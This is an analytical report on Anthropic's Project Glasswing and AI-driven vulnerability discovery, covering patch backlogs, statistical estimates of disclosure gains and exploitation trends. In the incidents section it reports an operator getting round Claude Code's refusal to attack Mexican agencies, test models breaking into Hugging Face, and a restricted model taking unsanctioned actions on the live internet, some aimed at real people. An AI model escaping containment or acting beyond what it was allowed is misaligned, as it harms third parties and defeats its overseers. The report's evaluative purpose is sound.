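The model also doesn't account for who does the work or who pays for it. In commercial software, the same company often bears all the costs, but in open source, the developer of the AI model pays for the search and volunteers may do much of the remaining work. A month before Glasswing began, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some were now getting hundreds at once, each of which might take two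 to eight unpaid hours. At that rate, the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without outside review would take 6,450 to 25,800 hours, or very roughly 4 to 14 years of one person's full-time work.

Good reports take less time to verify. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, even the raw output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. When a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify the flaw immediately. This reduces *C*_V, but someone still has to write and release the patch.

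### Why patches lag

In its May update, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it in the spring to report vulnerabilities more slowly because they needed time to design patches. It acknowledged that it was adding to the load of "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". It expected the patch count to rise, because most of the 90 days that maintainers normally have before publication still remained and because it was probably missing some fixes released without an advisory.

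Both reasons were fair at the time. The total also doesn't show that maintainers were patching the worst flaws first. They had patched 75 of the 530 reported findings that Anthropic considered high or critical severity (14%), compared with 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). A low patch rate is much less worrying if most of the remaining flaws are minor. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched flaws. Including those still open after two months would raise it.

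By November the 90-day deadline no longer explained much of the backlog from May. If it had been the main cause of the delay, the number of patches should have jumped in late summer. The dashboard listed 97 patches in May, 421 in early September and 629 in November, a little over 20 a week both before and after September. Garrity's claim that only 15 more fixes appeared after September comes from the list of individual findings, whose totals don't match the dashboard's. The number of patches rose, as Anthropic predicted, but at a steady pace while reports kept accumulating.

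At that rate, patching was slow compared with the head start. Open-weight models first completed a simulated attack on a company network in July. More than a month later, Anthropic knew of only 421 patches, and users may not have installed all of them.

The curl maintainers took the more drastic step of refusing all vulnerability reports throughout July, and several other projects also took time off. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers recovered, worked on features they had been neglecting, and had no emergencies. None of curl's commercial users seemed worried. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause, though it would have been surprising if they had.

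Anthropic is addressing its own share of the bottleneck with OSS Scanner, which sends findings directly to maintainers instead of through the outside firms. Maintainers get the findings sooner but have to check them themselves. Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and maintainers can pause it. Unvalidated findings also carry no mandatory 90-day deadline. This relieves some of the pressure on maintainers, but a flaw may stay unpatched for longer without anyone outside the project knowing. Stenberg thinks it reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the flaws reported to it continue to be so minor.

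Other measures aim to reduce the cost of each report or repair. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the foundation's security team first recorded which parts of each project's system are trusted and which attacks are out of scope. Scans that used these descriptions cost about a fifth less because the models focused on the parts that mattered. Such descriptions might also have reduced the number of findings in curl that were "just bugs". Anthropic's $35 million fund, announced in August, supports patching more directly. According to TNW (2026), it will pay for repairing live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, for tools that automate scanning and patching, and for designs that rule out whole classes of attack. However, the fund consists of credits, and if these can be spent only on running models, they will produce more draft patches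 for maintainers who already lack the time to review them.

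## Did access itself make the difference?

The number of serious flaws disclosed by the largest software makers rose sharply after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Epoch AI tracked CVE records from 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Oracle. The number of high- or critical-severity records exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives about 1,500 such records for June. A later update by Epoch AI (2026) gives about 2,500 for July, roughly five times the highest monthly total before the launch.

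To attribute this rise to the restricted model, an evaluator has to estimate how many flaws the same firms would have published without it. This number is hard to estimate because several other things changed at about the same time.

### What else changed

Project Glasswing gave participants free usage credits as well as access to a model. Epoch AI notes that more spending on the search for flaws could explain part of the rise.

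The firms with access also used other AI tools. According to SANS NewsBites (2026), Microsoft's May update fixed 16 flaws, four of them critical, that the company found with help from its own multi-model scanning system. Palo Alto Networks published 26 CVE records that month and said frontier AI models had found most of them. Those models included OpenAI's as well as Mythos Preview.

Changes in reporting can alter CVE totals even when the software stays the same. The Linux project began issuing its own CVE records in February 2024 and soon published thousands for routine bug fixes. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that publications from January to April 2026 were 46% above the February forecast by FIRST, an association of security response teams. Gamblin attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly scaled up. APNIC's *Rising CVEs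 in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by mid-year FIRST's forecasters named both AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting as causes.

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that the number of records in the first ten months of the year more than doubled, from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. Six issuers accounted for two-thirds of the increase. The share of records rated high or critical also rose, but among a fixed set of issuers it had been rising every year since 2023. Lbath and colleagues could not determine how much of the growth was due to AI, because few records name the tool behind a finding. In each quarter of 2026, only 2.4% to 2.8% of records named an AI system.

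Finder credits don't reliably show which programme led to a discovery either. In April, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products connected to them, and 40 credited its researchers or their collaborators. Only one could be tied explicitly to Glasswing.

Epoch AI's list also mixes firms that had access with firms that may not have. Adobe, Intel, Oracle and SAP are on it, but none was a launch partner. As a rough comparison, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* shows that serious records from all issuers averaged about 1,630 a month in 2025, and were 57% above that level in April and 99% above it in May. The 21 organisations therefore outpaced the total, as one would expect if access helped. But the total was already 79% above the 2025 average in March, before the announcement, and early use by Glasswing's partners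 is unlikely to explain all of that.

### Comparing one change with another

Mosk's study of November 2026 is the most careful attempt to separate access from these other causes. It uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group that received something with the change over the same period in a group that did not. The second group's change is an estimate of how much the first group would have changed anyway.

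In Mosk, the firms with access published an average of about 29 flaws each per month in the six months before the launch and about 116 in the six months after, four times as many. Over the same period, the average monthly total for flaws in Chinese firms' products rose 23%, from 157 to 193. If the number of flaws published by the firms with access would also have risen 23% without the model, they would have published about 36 each per month. They published 3.2 times that number, and the method attributes the difference to access.

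The method assumes that the two groups' published output would have grown by the same proportion if Glasswing had never happened. The groups can differ in size and publishing rate. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but an analyst can check whether the groups' output changed proportionally before Glasswing and look for other events that affected only one group.

The group with access consists of the twelve launch partners and IBM, which Mosk counts from May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. They make a useful comparison because Anthropic's terms barred them throughout, so none could have joined quietly when the programme expanded in June. Many also make similar products, such as phones, cameras and network equipment. Mosk assigned each flaw to the company whose product contained it, not to the company that found it, and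 added Chinese flaws that appear only in China's national database.

Adding Russian firms gives the same result, but this is hardly a separate test, because few Russian companies publish CVE records and the nine in the sample contributed only ten flaws.

Mosk's other comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not launch partners, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks. They resemble the partners more closely, but some may have received access in June, so this comparison ends in May.

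### Did China change its disclosure rules?

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. It also bars researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, and the firms with access would have looked better by comparison.

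Mosk looked for signs of such a change. Chinese companies control the CVE records they issue, but an independent issuer can publish a flaw in a Chinese product without the company's help. Tighter rules should therefore have reduced the companies' own records and increased the independent share. Instead, the companies' own records rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the independent share hardly changed, from 63% to 61%. Tighter rules should also have discouraged outside researchers, who depend on publication for credit and payment, but the number credited for flaws in Chinese products rose from 50 to 57 a month.

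Some of the other checks are weaker. The typical delay between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record grew from 1.6 to 8.1 days, but it had been 7.9 days in 2024. Flaws published only in the national database had almost disappeared by September 2025, so that source could not reveal a later restriction. VulDB, an independent issuer, published 172 records for Chinese products in April and 18 in July, then recovered in August. This dip lowered the Chinese total for a few months and may have slightly inflated the estimated effect of access. No public source can show whether the authorities withheld flaws that never reached any database.

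### How much disclosures rose

Compared with the Chinese firms, the firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120%, or roughly 36 additional flaws per firm per month. Mosk's main estimate is lower than the calculation from averages because it gives each firm equal weight. Google and Microsoft had very large increases, so they dominate any calculation based on totals.

The table converts Mosk's main estimates into percentages. The last column gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, at the usual 95% level.

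| Comparison | Period | Estimated rise in disclosures | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms, each firm weighted equally | Oct 2025 – Sep 2026 | 119% | 46% to 228% |
| Same firms, based on total flaws | Oct 2025 – Sep 2026 | 211% | 75% to 454% |
| Only the 27 Chinese firms Mosk identified by name | Oct 2025 – Sep 2026 | About 90% | – |
| Chinese firms, allowing for an existing upward trend among firms with access | Jan 2024 – Sep 2026 | 99% | 32% to 199% |
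| Chinese firms, with a separate effect from February for Claude Opus 4.6 | Oct 2025 – Sep 2026 | 63% | 3% to 158% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | Oct 2025 – May 2026 | 40% | −5% to 107% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | −3% | −21% to 18% |

The pretend launch is a useful check because a method prone to false positives would probably have produced one in 2025 as well.

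The group with access had only 13 firms, so one or two could drive the result. When Mosk left out each firm in turn, the estimate stayed between 100% and 139%. Mosk also calculated a separate effect for each firm. If the true average effect were zero, an average this far from zero would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

Mosk also estimated the gap between the groups month by month. Three to six months before access, the firms with access were between 38% below and 3% above their February position relative to the Chinese firms. These differences were not statistically significant, but 38% is too large to call the earlier trend clearly flat. The gap opened in March, when the partners already had the model, and grew most after June.

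The Chinese group is also a weak comparison because few of its firms published any flaws. Only 99 firms across both groups did so during the twelve months, which means about two-thirds of the Chinese firms published none. These firms show no growth regardless of industry trends, so the main estimate is close to a simple before-and-after comparison of the firms with access. The estimates based on total flaws and on the 27 named firms depend much less on firms that published nothing, and both still show a large rise.

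### Access to Mythos Preview, or to American AI?

Chinese firms did not have Mythos Preview. According to Mosk, they also could not use the leading public American models, and their domestic alternatives were further behind. Comparing American firms with them therefore measures the value of all the tools American firms had, but an evaluator of Glasswing needs to know how much Mythos Preview added to the public models.

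Mosk tested part of this by estimating a separate effect starting in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public. The rise attributed to Mythos Preview fell from 119% to 63%, and the February effect was 57%. The test may understate Mythos Preview's effect, because only data from February and March can separate the two effects, and partners were already using the restricted model in March. On the other hand, the test could overstate it, because it does not account for GPT-5.5, which was released later in April, or for newer public Claude models.

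The 26 large non-Chinese firms are a better comparison group because they could use the public models. The firms with access disclosed about 40% more flaws than these firms, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The full effect may be larger, because the data cover only two months after the launch and companies often take longer than that to publish a flaw.

The estimate may also be too low because some of these 26 firms were probably among the unnamed organisations with early access. Cloudflare, for example, is in Mosk's comparison group but was using Mythos Preview by late May. It publishes only about one CVE record a month, so it can't have affected the estimate much, but an outsider can't tell how many other firms in the group also had access.

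Oracle shows the same problem on a larger scale. It was not a launch partner, but its disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 67 in April and May, and to 719 from June to September. Oracle may have joined Glasswing in June, used another model or changed how it reports flaws. The public records don't distinguish between these explanations.

The firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws per firm per month to about 32. Mosk considers this the most direct evidence that access produced new knowledge inside the firms, and a change in how the firms handled outsiders' reports would not easily explain it. But the internal teams account for only about a third of the total rise, or two-fifths if flaws also count as internal when the vendor's own advisory credits no one with finding them.

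Outsiders' reports to the same firms also tripled, from 18 to 54 per firm per month. Some of these outsiders may have had access, for example because they worked for another partner. But researchers with no listed employer account for about a quarter of the total rise, and Anthropic had not given the model to independent researchers. Many of the outsiders had received no credit for any flaw in 2024. Lbath and colleagues found the same pattern across all software, where first-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026. Better public models and greater interest in finding bugs are likely reasons. A substantial part of the increase at firms with access therefore probably did not depend on the restricted model.

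Access probably increased disclosures, but the best estimate of its contribution beyond public models is closer to 40% than to 120%. That estimate includes the combined effect of the model, the free credits and the encouragement partners received to use them, so a company that got only the model might have achieved less.

### Were the additional flaws important, and did firms fix them?

Mosk found no sign that firms inflated their disclosure counts by publishing trivial bugs. High-impact flaws, which Mosk defines as those with above-median potential damage to a system, rose by about 150% relative to Chinese firms. Flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled.

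The increase also extended to flaws that are harder for AI to find. Memory-handling errors, which rose by about 90%, often crash the program, so a model can easily check its own findings. More complex flaws, such as missing permission checks, rose by about 105%. A missing permission check is harder to confirm automatically because someone has to know who is supposed to have permission.

Mosk next asked whether the firms had published a backlog of old reports. A company reserves a CVE number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and publishes the record later. A backlog would have shown long gaps between those dates, but the median gap at firms with access fell from 75 to 22 days, and the number of flaws with gaps over 90 days did not change. The gap can be misleading if a company reserves the number only when its fix is ready, but even then, releasing old reports that already had numbers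 would not explain the increase.

The firms did not become slower at repairing the flaws they disclosed. Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, passes them to vendors, and records the dates of each report and fix. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% relative to other vendors. Linux distributions, which package other people's software and pass fixes on to users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix. Lbath and colleagues also found no lasting slowdown in Zero Day Initiative cases across all vendors. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, although it reached 148 days in the latest quarter, based on only 28 fixed cases.

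These results cover only flaws that vendors eventually fixed and disclosed. A firm could fix some reported flaws at its usual speed while hundreds of others waited. Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic announced in May. The two figures count different things, but the gap is large enough that some flaws could be unpublished because firms lack the capacity to fix them. The long queue of reports from Anthropic's open-source search is consistent with that possibility, though most of those reports concern volunteer projects rather than these companies.

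### Outside researchers moved elsewhere

Access at large firms also affected people who earn money by finding flaws in those firms' products. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Mosk calculated how much of each researcher's 2024 work was on products of the firms with access, then tracked the researchers' credits from January 2025 to September 2026.

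After the launch, researchers who had worked only on those products reported 57% fewer flaws in them than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' products, and they were as likely as before to be active in a given month. Mosk concludes that they moved to code where they did not have to compete with a company's own AI-assisted search. If so, firms without access also got some of the benefit.

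The 57% figure compares established researchers with one another. Overall, outsiders' reports to the firms with access tripled, mostly because of newcomers. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on these firms' products, the effect was small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw per person every two years.

Other causes could have contributed to the shift. Mosk's monthly estimates show that the researchers' advantage in these products was already shrinking during 2025. Also, researchers chosen for a productive year in one area often do less there later, even if nothing else changes.

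Bug bounties also changed. Pesoli and colleagues note that Google adjusted its Android and Chrome rewards to favour high-value reports. Lbath and colleagues list rule changes that required proof with each report, in Google's open-source programme in March and at Microsoft-owned GitHub in May. A researcher might have left Google's or Microsoft's products because the work paid less or required more effort. Companies may have changed their rules partly in response to AI, but not necessarily because of Mythos Preview. A study of payments and rejected reports could help separate these explanations, but public credits record only successful findings.

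The large inflow of newcomers suggests another explanation. Established researchers may have faced as much competition from outsiders using public AI models as from the firms' internal teams. In that case, researchers would have moved even if Anthropic had released nothing.

### Why a falling share of exploited flaws proves little

Publishing a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders, so Mosk checked whether attackers used the additional disclosures, using two catalogues of flaws with evidence of real attacks. One is from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the other from VulnCheck. Before the launch, 1.4% of the flaws in products of the firms with access were exploited within a month of being published. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

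Publishing more flaws can produce the same fall in the share that attackers exploit, without preventing any attacks. Suppose a group of firms publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. The firms then use a better tool and publish 2,500 flaws, and attackers exploit the same 14. The share falls by 0.84 points to 0.56%, which is almost as large a fall as in Mosk's result.

The real numbers closely resemble this example. Before the launch, the firms with access published about 340 flaws a month, of which attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months (1.9%). In April and May they published about 670 a month, and attackers still exploited about 6.5 (1.0%). The same dilution appears across all software. According to The Next Web, known exploited flaws rose by 10% over six months while CVE records rose by 45%.

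Mosk recognises the problem and describes the lower share as dilution. The table compares the changes in shares with the changes in numbers, both measured against the 26 large non-Chinese firms. The Chinese group is a less suitable comparison because it had only eight flaws that attackers exploited within three months, and evidence of attacks on Chinese products typically appears much later.

| Outcome | Share before launch | Change in share | Change in number (95% range) |
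|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | 1.64% | −0.61 points, not significant | +11% (−54% to +164%) |
| Exploited within three months | 1.89% | −1.24 points | −34% (−68% to +38%) |
| Zero-day exploitation | 1.42% | −0.87 points | −29% (−73% to +84%) |
| Public exploit code within three months | 3.15% | +0.95 points, not significant | +65% (−2% to +178%) |

None of the changes in the number of exploited flaws is statistically significant, and the uncertainty ranges are very wide. Mosk's claim that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks holds for exploitation within three months, but the one-month count is too imprecise to rule out a doubling. The numbers are compatible with a useful reduction, no change or a moderate increase.

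A head start should reduce zero-day exploitation in particular. The share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting at publication fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

The objection also applies to these zero-day shares, and may apply even more strongly. Companies often learn of a zero-day flaw by detecting an attack, but when they find a flaw by scanning their own code, usually nobody is attacking it yet. Adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning to the total lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. Mosk adjusted for the type and severity of each flaw, but that doesn't remove the difference in how the flaws were found.

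Extra disclosures don't reduce the number of zero-days, so the objection wouldn't apply to a clear fall in that number. The estimate is a 29% fall, but the range runs from a 73% fall to an 84% rise. This result is therefore not reliable evidence that access prevented zero-day attacks.

The absence of a clear fall is not strong evidence that access failed to help, either. The firms with access normally have about four zero-days a month, so the expected total for April and May is about eight, or four if access had halved the underlying rate. But even at the old rate, four or fewer would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so two months of data could not reliably detect a halving. Before the launch, attackers had also probably developed many of the exploits they used in April and May, so any benefit should take time to appear.

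Mosk nevertheless concludes in the abstract that frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. The data partly support this, because most of the additional flaws were not known to be under attack. But the repairs prevented harm only if attackers would have found those flaws later, which the data don't show. Mosk is more cautious in the body of the paper and calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive.

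Some evidence suggests that the additional flaws were worth finding. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a published flaw in the next 30 days, gave them about the same scores as earlier flaws. Soon after publication, however, those scores depend largely on a flaw's features, such as its type and whether exploit code exists, and less on observed attacks. The number of flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two-thirds, so attackers had more ready-made code available, though they had not visibly used it.

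### What the comparison leaves out

Mosk covers only the flaws that firms disclosed, not all those they found. A partner that found 500 flaws and quietly fixed them before releasing a product would show no improvement, while one that began publishing minor flaws it used to fix silently would appear to improve a great deal. Counts of disclosures also don't measure how many flaws remain in the software.

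The study measures when vendors release fixes but not when users install them. This matters especially for the exploitation results, since users who have not updated remain exposed. When a company doubles the number of patches it releases, its users have twice as many to install and may fall behind.

The estimates also can't be extended to a world in which everyone had access. The 13 firms are among the largest in the industry and employ engineers who can check and fix the flaws a model finds. A small company might find just as many but be unable to fix them. Some effects would also change under universal access, because outside researchers could no longer move to products whose makers lack the model. Those makers now include the Chinese firms that the policy leaves at a disadvantage.

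Above all, Mosk compares firms with and without access to Mythos Preview while its release was restricted and attackers did not have it. None of the firms faced an open release, so comparing them cannot show whether restriction worked better than open release would have. A finding that access helps defenders supports giving the model to more of them at least as much as it supports keeping the group small. The case for restriction depends on what attackers would have done with the model, which Mosk's data cannot show.

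## Did attacks and disruptions increase?

Attackers used more software flaws in 2026 than in 2025, including more within a month of the flaws' publication. Investigators have linked the best-known AI-assisted campaigns to public and open-weight models, but not to any restricted model. Defenders also caused some disruption. In October, for example, governments took websites offline while they repaired PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's sites.

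### Four kinds of incident

These events have different causes, so a simple total would reveal little about controlled access. The table separates four kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | What it means for a programme | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the restricted model | Counts directly against the programme, because the restriction failed | None among the campaigns described below |
| Misuse of a public or rival model | Shows what attackers can do without the restricted model | Breaches of nine Mexican government agencies |
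| Attacks on a flaw that the programme disclosed | A cost of disclosure, to weigh against the attacks that the patch prevents | Attempts to exploit the PHP flaws |
| Outages caused by hurried patching | A cost even if no attacker ever uses the flaw | Shutdowns of PHP sites |

According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), one capable operator carried out the Mexican breaches in 2025 and 2026 with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Claude Code at first refused to scout the networks, but within 40 minutes the operator had got round the refusal and begun live attacks. Because anyone can use these tools, the breaches are not evidence against Glasswing. They do suggest that a general release with safeguards, one of the alternatives to Glasswing, can give little more protection than an open release.

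Attacks on a disclosed flaw are harder to assess. On 17 July, the security firm Searchlight Cyber published two WordPress flaws it had found with OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers then used them to install backdoors on web servers, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026). These attacks count as a harm of a controlled-access programme only if Searchlight Cyber was working within one. Even then, the patch may have prevented more attacks than publishing the flaws caused.

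Accidents during testing don't fit any of the four kinds. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that they had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Willison (2026) describes a separate case later that month, in which AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test attempts. Most involved the restricted model Mythos 5, and some targeted real people, though none succeeded. An authorised tester was using the model, so the case is evidence about containment during tests, not about how users are vetted.

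### What each measure can miss

| Measure | Baseline | Usual delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploited flaws | 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025 | Days to years, until somebody detects an attack | Undetected attacks; better detection looks like more attacks |
| Time from publication to first exploitation | Median of 120 days in 2025 | Flaws that attackers use late enter the figures late | The choice of flaws; late publication of CVE records |
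| Breaches | 881 US ransomware victims listed in the second quarter of 2026 | Weeks to months | Victims who pay or stay silent; break-ins that need no software flaw |
| Losses | $5.4 billion from one faulty update in 2024 | Months to years | Uninsured and unreported losses |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that the 884 flaws come from VulnCheck's catalogue. They average about 74 a month. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 from January to June, or about 82 a month. By mid-November, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws during the year, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). If the two 2026 totals are comparable, VulnCheck added 868 of these flaws after June, or roughly 190 a month.

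Exploitation grew much more slowly than disclosure in the first half of the year. Since then, the two appear to have grown at about the same pace, with exploited flaws remaining at around 1.4% of new CVE records. The half-year figures alone are therefore too reassuring.

Better detection probably explains part of the later rise. VulnCheck runs decoys, deliberately vulnerable systems that record attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how the company set up decoy copies of a medical-records program after publishing flaws in it on 8 November. The first attacks came the next day. Attackers tried to exploit eight flaws, and VulnCheck automatically added all of them to its catalogue. Some might not have appeared there without the decoys.

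The US agency CISA had listed none of the eight in its catalogue. In the first half of the year, it had listed only 12 of the 61 newly exploited flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoys. Even so, additions to CISA's catalogue also rose, by 37% in a year, while CVE records rose 105%, according to figures from Cisco's research unit Talos cited in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

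Both catalogues will keep growing as evidence about this year's flaws comes in. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's half-year total, 61% were more than a month old when the first evidence of exploitation appeared, and 11% were more than four years old. A third were in content management systems, often in WordPress plugins. A programme for large software makers could hardly have affected those.

Counts of attack attempts are even less reliable, because a single flaw can dominate them. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that attempts to steal credentials from VulnCheck's decoys rose from about 17,000 in July to 99,000 in October. One flaw from 2025 accounted for 68,000 of October's attempts.

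The number of ordinary users who encountered exploits rose by 21% on Windows and 37% on Linux between the second and third quarters, according to Kaspersky figures reported in CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026). An encounter is not necessarily a successful attack, since security software may block the exploit.

### How quickly attackers use new flaws

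Published figures for the time to exploitation differ widely. VulnCheck's median was 80 days in the first half of 2026. The security company Rapid7's average was three days in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In November, the cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth put the average at minus seven days.

VulnCheck includes flaws that were years old when attackers first used them. Rapid7's average covers high-severity flaws, and its report tracks only 43 newly exploited ones. An average can be negative because attackers use some flaws before publication. Suppose attackers first use one flaw 60 days before publication, one on the day, and three others 2, 5 and 18 days afterwards. The average is minus seven days, but the median is two days after publication.

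A median can also fall simply because there are more new flaws to attack. VulnCheck's breakdown by age is more informative.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025, average per half-year | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days after | 114 | 156 |
| More than a year after | 160 | 148 |

Exploitation of flaws on or before the day they were published fell slightly, while exploitation during the following month nearly doubled. This pattern is consistent with AI mainly helping attackers build exploits from patches and public notices. But Glasswing was running for less than half of the period, and the number of published flaws was growing, so the figures don't establish a cause.

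The first row also overstates zero-day exploitation, because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw after the vendor announces it but before its CVE record appears. This may have become more common. Willison quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, who said in August that GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign CVE numbers instead of two or three days. Such delays make exploitation look earlier relative to the CVE record, even if attackers are no faster.

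Attackers sometimes react very quickly. A maintainer of the programming language OCaml reported that probes for a flaw reached a website about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion.

### Breaches, losses and developers' reports

Ransomware gangs often post the names of their victims online. Rapid7 counted 1,112 US victims in the third quarter, 26% more than the 881 that Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026) gives for the second. However, the second quarter began only days before Glasswing, so it is not a pre-programme baseline. Many break-ins also need no software flaw. CSIS cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that identity weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations.

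Unlike these counts, developers' threat reports show which model an attacker used. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which its AI agent reportedly did most of the work. But a developer can detect misuse only on its own services. If attackers move to open-weight models run on their own machines, the number of reports may fall while attacks rise.

Rapid7 found that AI played an operational role in 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter. Its intelligence chief, Christiaan Beek, argued that the sharp increase in AI-driven vulnerability discovery had not led to a comparable rise in exploitation. VulnCheck's later figures cast some doubt on his claim. The 8% is probably a minimum, because investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

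### The PHP flaws of October

PHP's security team had known about the two flaws since at least 2024. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026), the team considered several fixes, each with drawbacks, and let the work stall because nobody saw a practical way to exploit the flaws. Outside researchers then found a practical way to exploit them with help from AI models.

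The security firm Calif found the flaws in August, using GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit OpenAI funded, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026). Wiz, a Google-owned security company, found them independently with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Wiz dates its first discovery to 19 August, six weeks before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, so it was using at least one model the public did not have.

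Calif and Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's restricted model at the time was GPT-5.6-Cyber. It is unclear whether they used Sol with ordinary safeguards or with the reduced ones available to vetted users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) names Calif as a collaborator in OpenAI's scheme for repairing open-source software. The find therefore probably counts as a result of OpenAI's wider defender programme, but it is not evidence that a restricted model was necessary.

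Wiz reported its findings on 24 August, and PHP released the patches 58 days later, on 21 October. Secrecy lasted until the day before the release, when the CVE numbers began circulating online, and PHP brought the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit, which helped other people develop their own exploits.

The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, also accused the security company Chainguard of breaking the agreed embargo. 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP* reports that Chainguard's chief executive apologised for publishing early. He said, however, that he had seen evidence that attackers were already trying to use the flaws. Others involved in the repair dispute that evidence.

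Operators in Britain, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands and Australia took government sites offline, mostly as a precaution. Australia's cybersecurity agency said it was not aware of active exploitation, according to Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). Cloudflare soon recorded millions of exploitation attempts. But on 22 October, the threat-intelligence firm Hunt.io told Reuters that the criminals it tracked did not seem to have built a working tool. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had seen anecdotal evidence of successful break-ins (The Indian Express).

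The episode included both attempted attacks on a disclosed flaw and outages caused by hurried patching. Nobody has established how many break-ins followed or whether any attacker knew of the flaws before the leak. Two teams using one of the same models had found them within weeks of each other, so an attacker might well have found them too. That is a good reason to think the repair was worth the disruption.

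### The US outages of November

A series of failures in the United States a few weeks later prompted fears of a coordinated attack.

| Date | Disruption | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft services, including email | US officials saw no sign of an attack |
| 13 November | Halt to flights nationwide for four and a half hours | Failure of a communications network |
| 16 November | Banking services, including at JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo | Software problem |
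| 17 November | Classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA; urgent PHP updates, according to CBS News |
| 17 November | Apple services, including iCloud and Apple Pay | Internal update, according to Apple |

In a 17 November post reproduced by NDTV, Perlroth warned of a "vulnpocalypse". She argued that AI was uncovering serious flaws so quickly that companies had to rush out updates, which made the updates more likely to break things. She also thought attackers could now find and exploit flaws faster than software makers could repair them. But she accepted that faulty updates might explain most of that week's failures.

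Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said there was no evidence that the incidents were related or that a criminal or hostile government had caused any of them. He declined to speculate about AI's role, but noted that companies sometimes cause temporary disruption when they patch their systems. His statement that there was no evidence of an attack is compatible with Perlroth's explanation, but the two differ on whether the outages had a common underlying cause.

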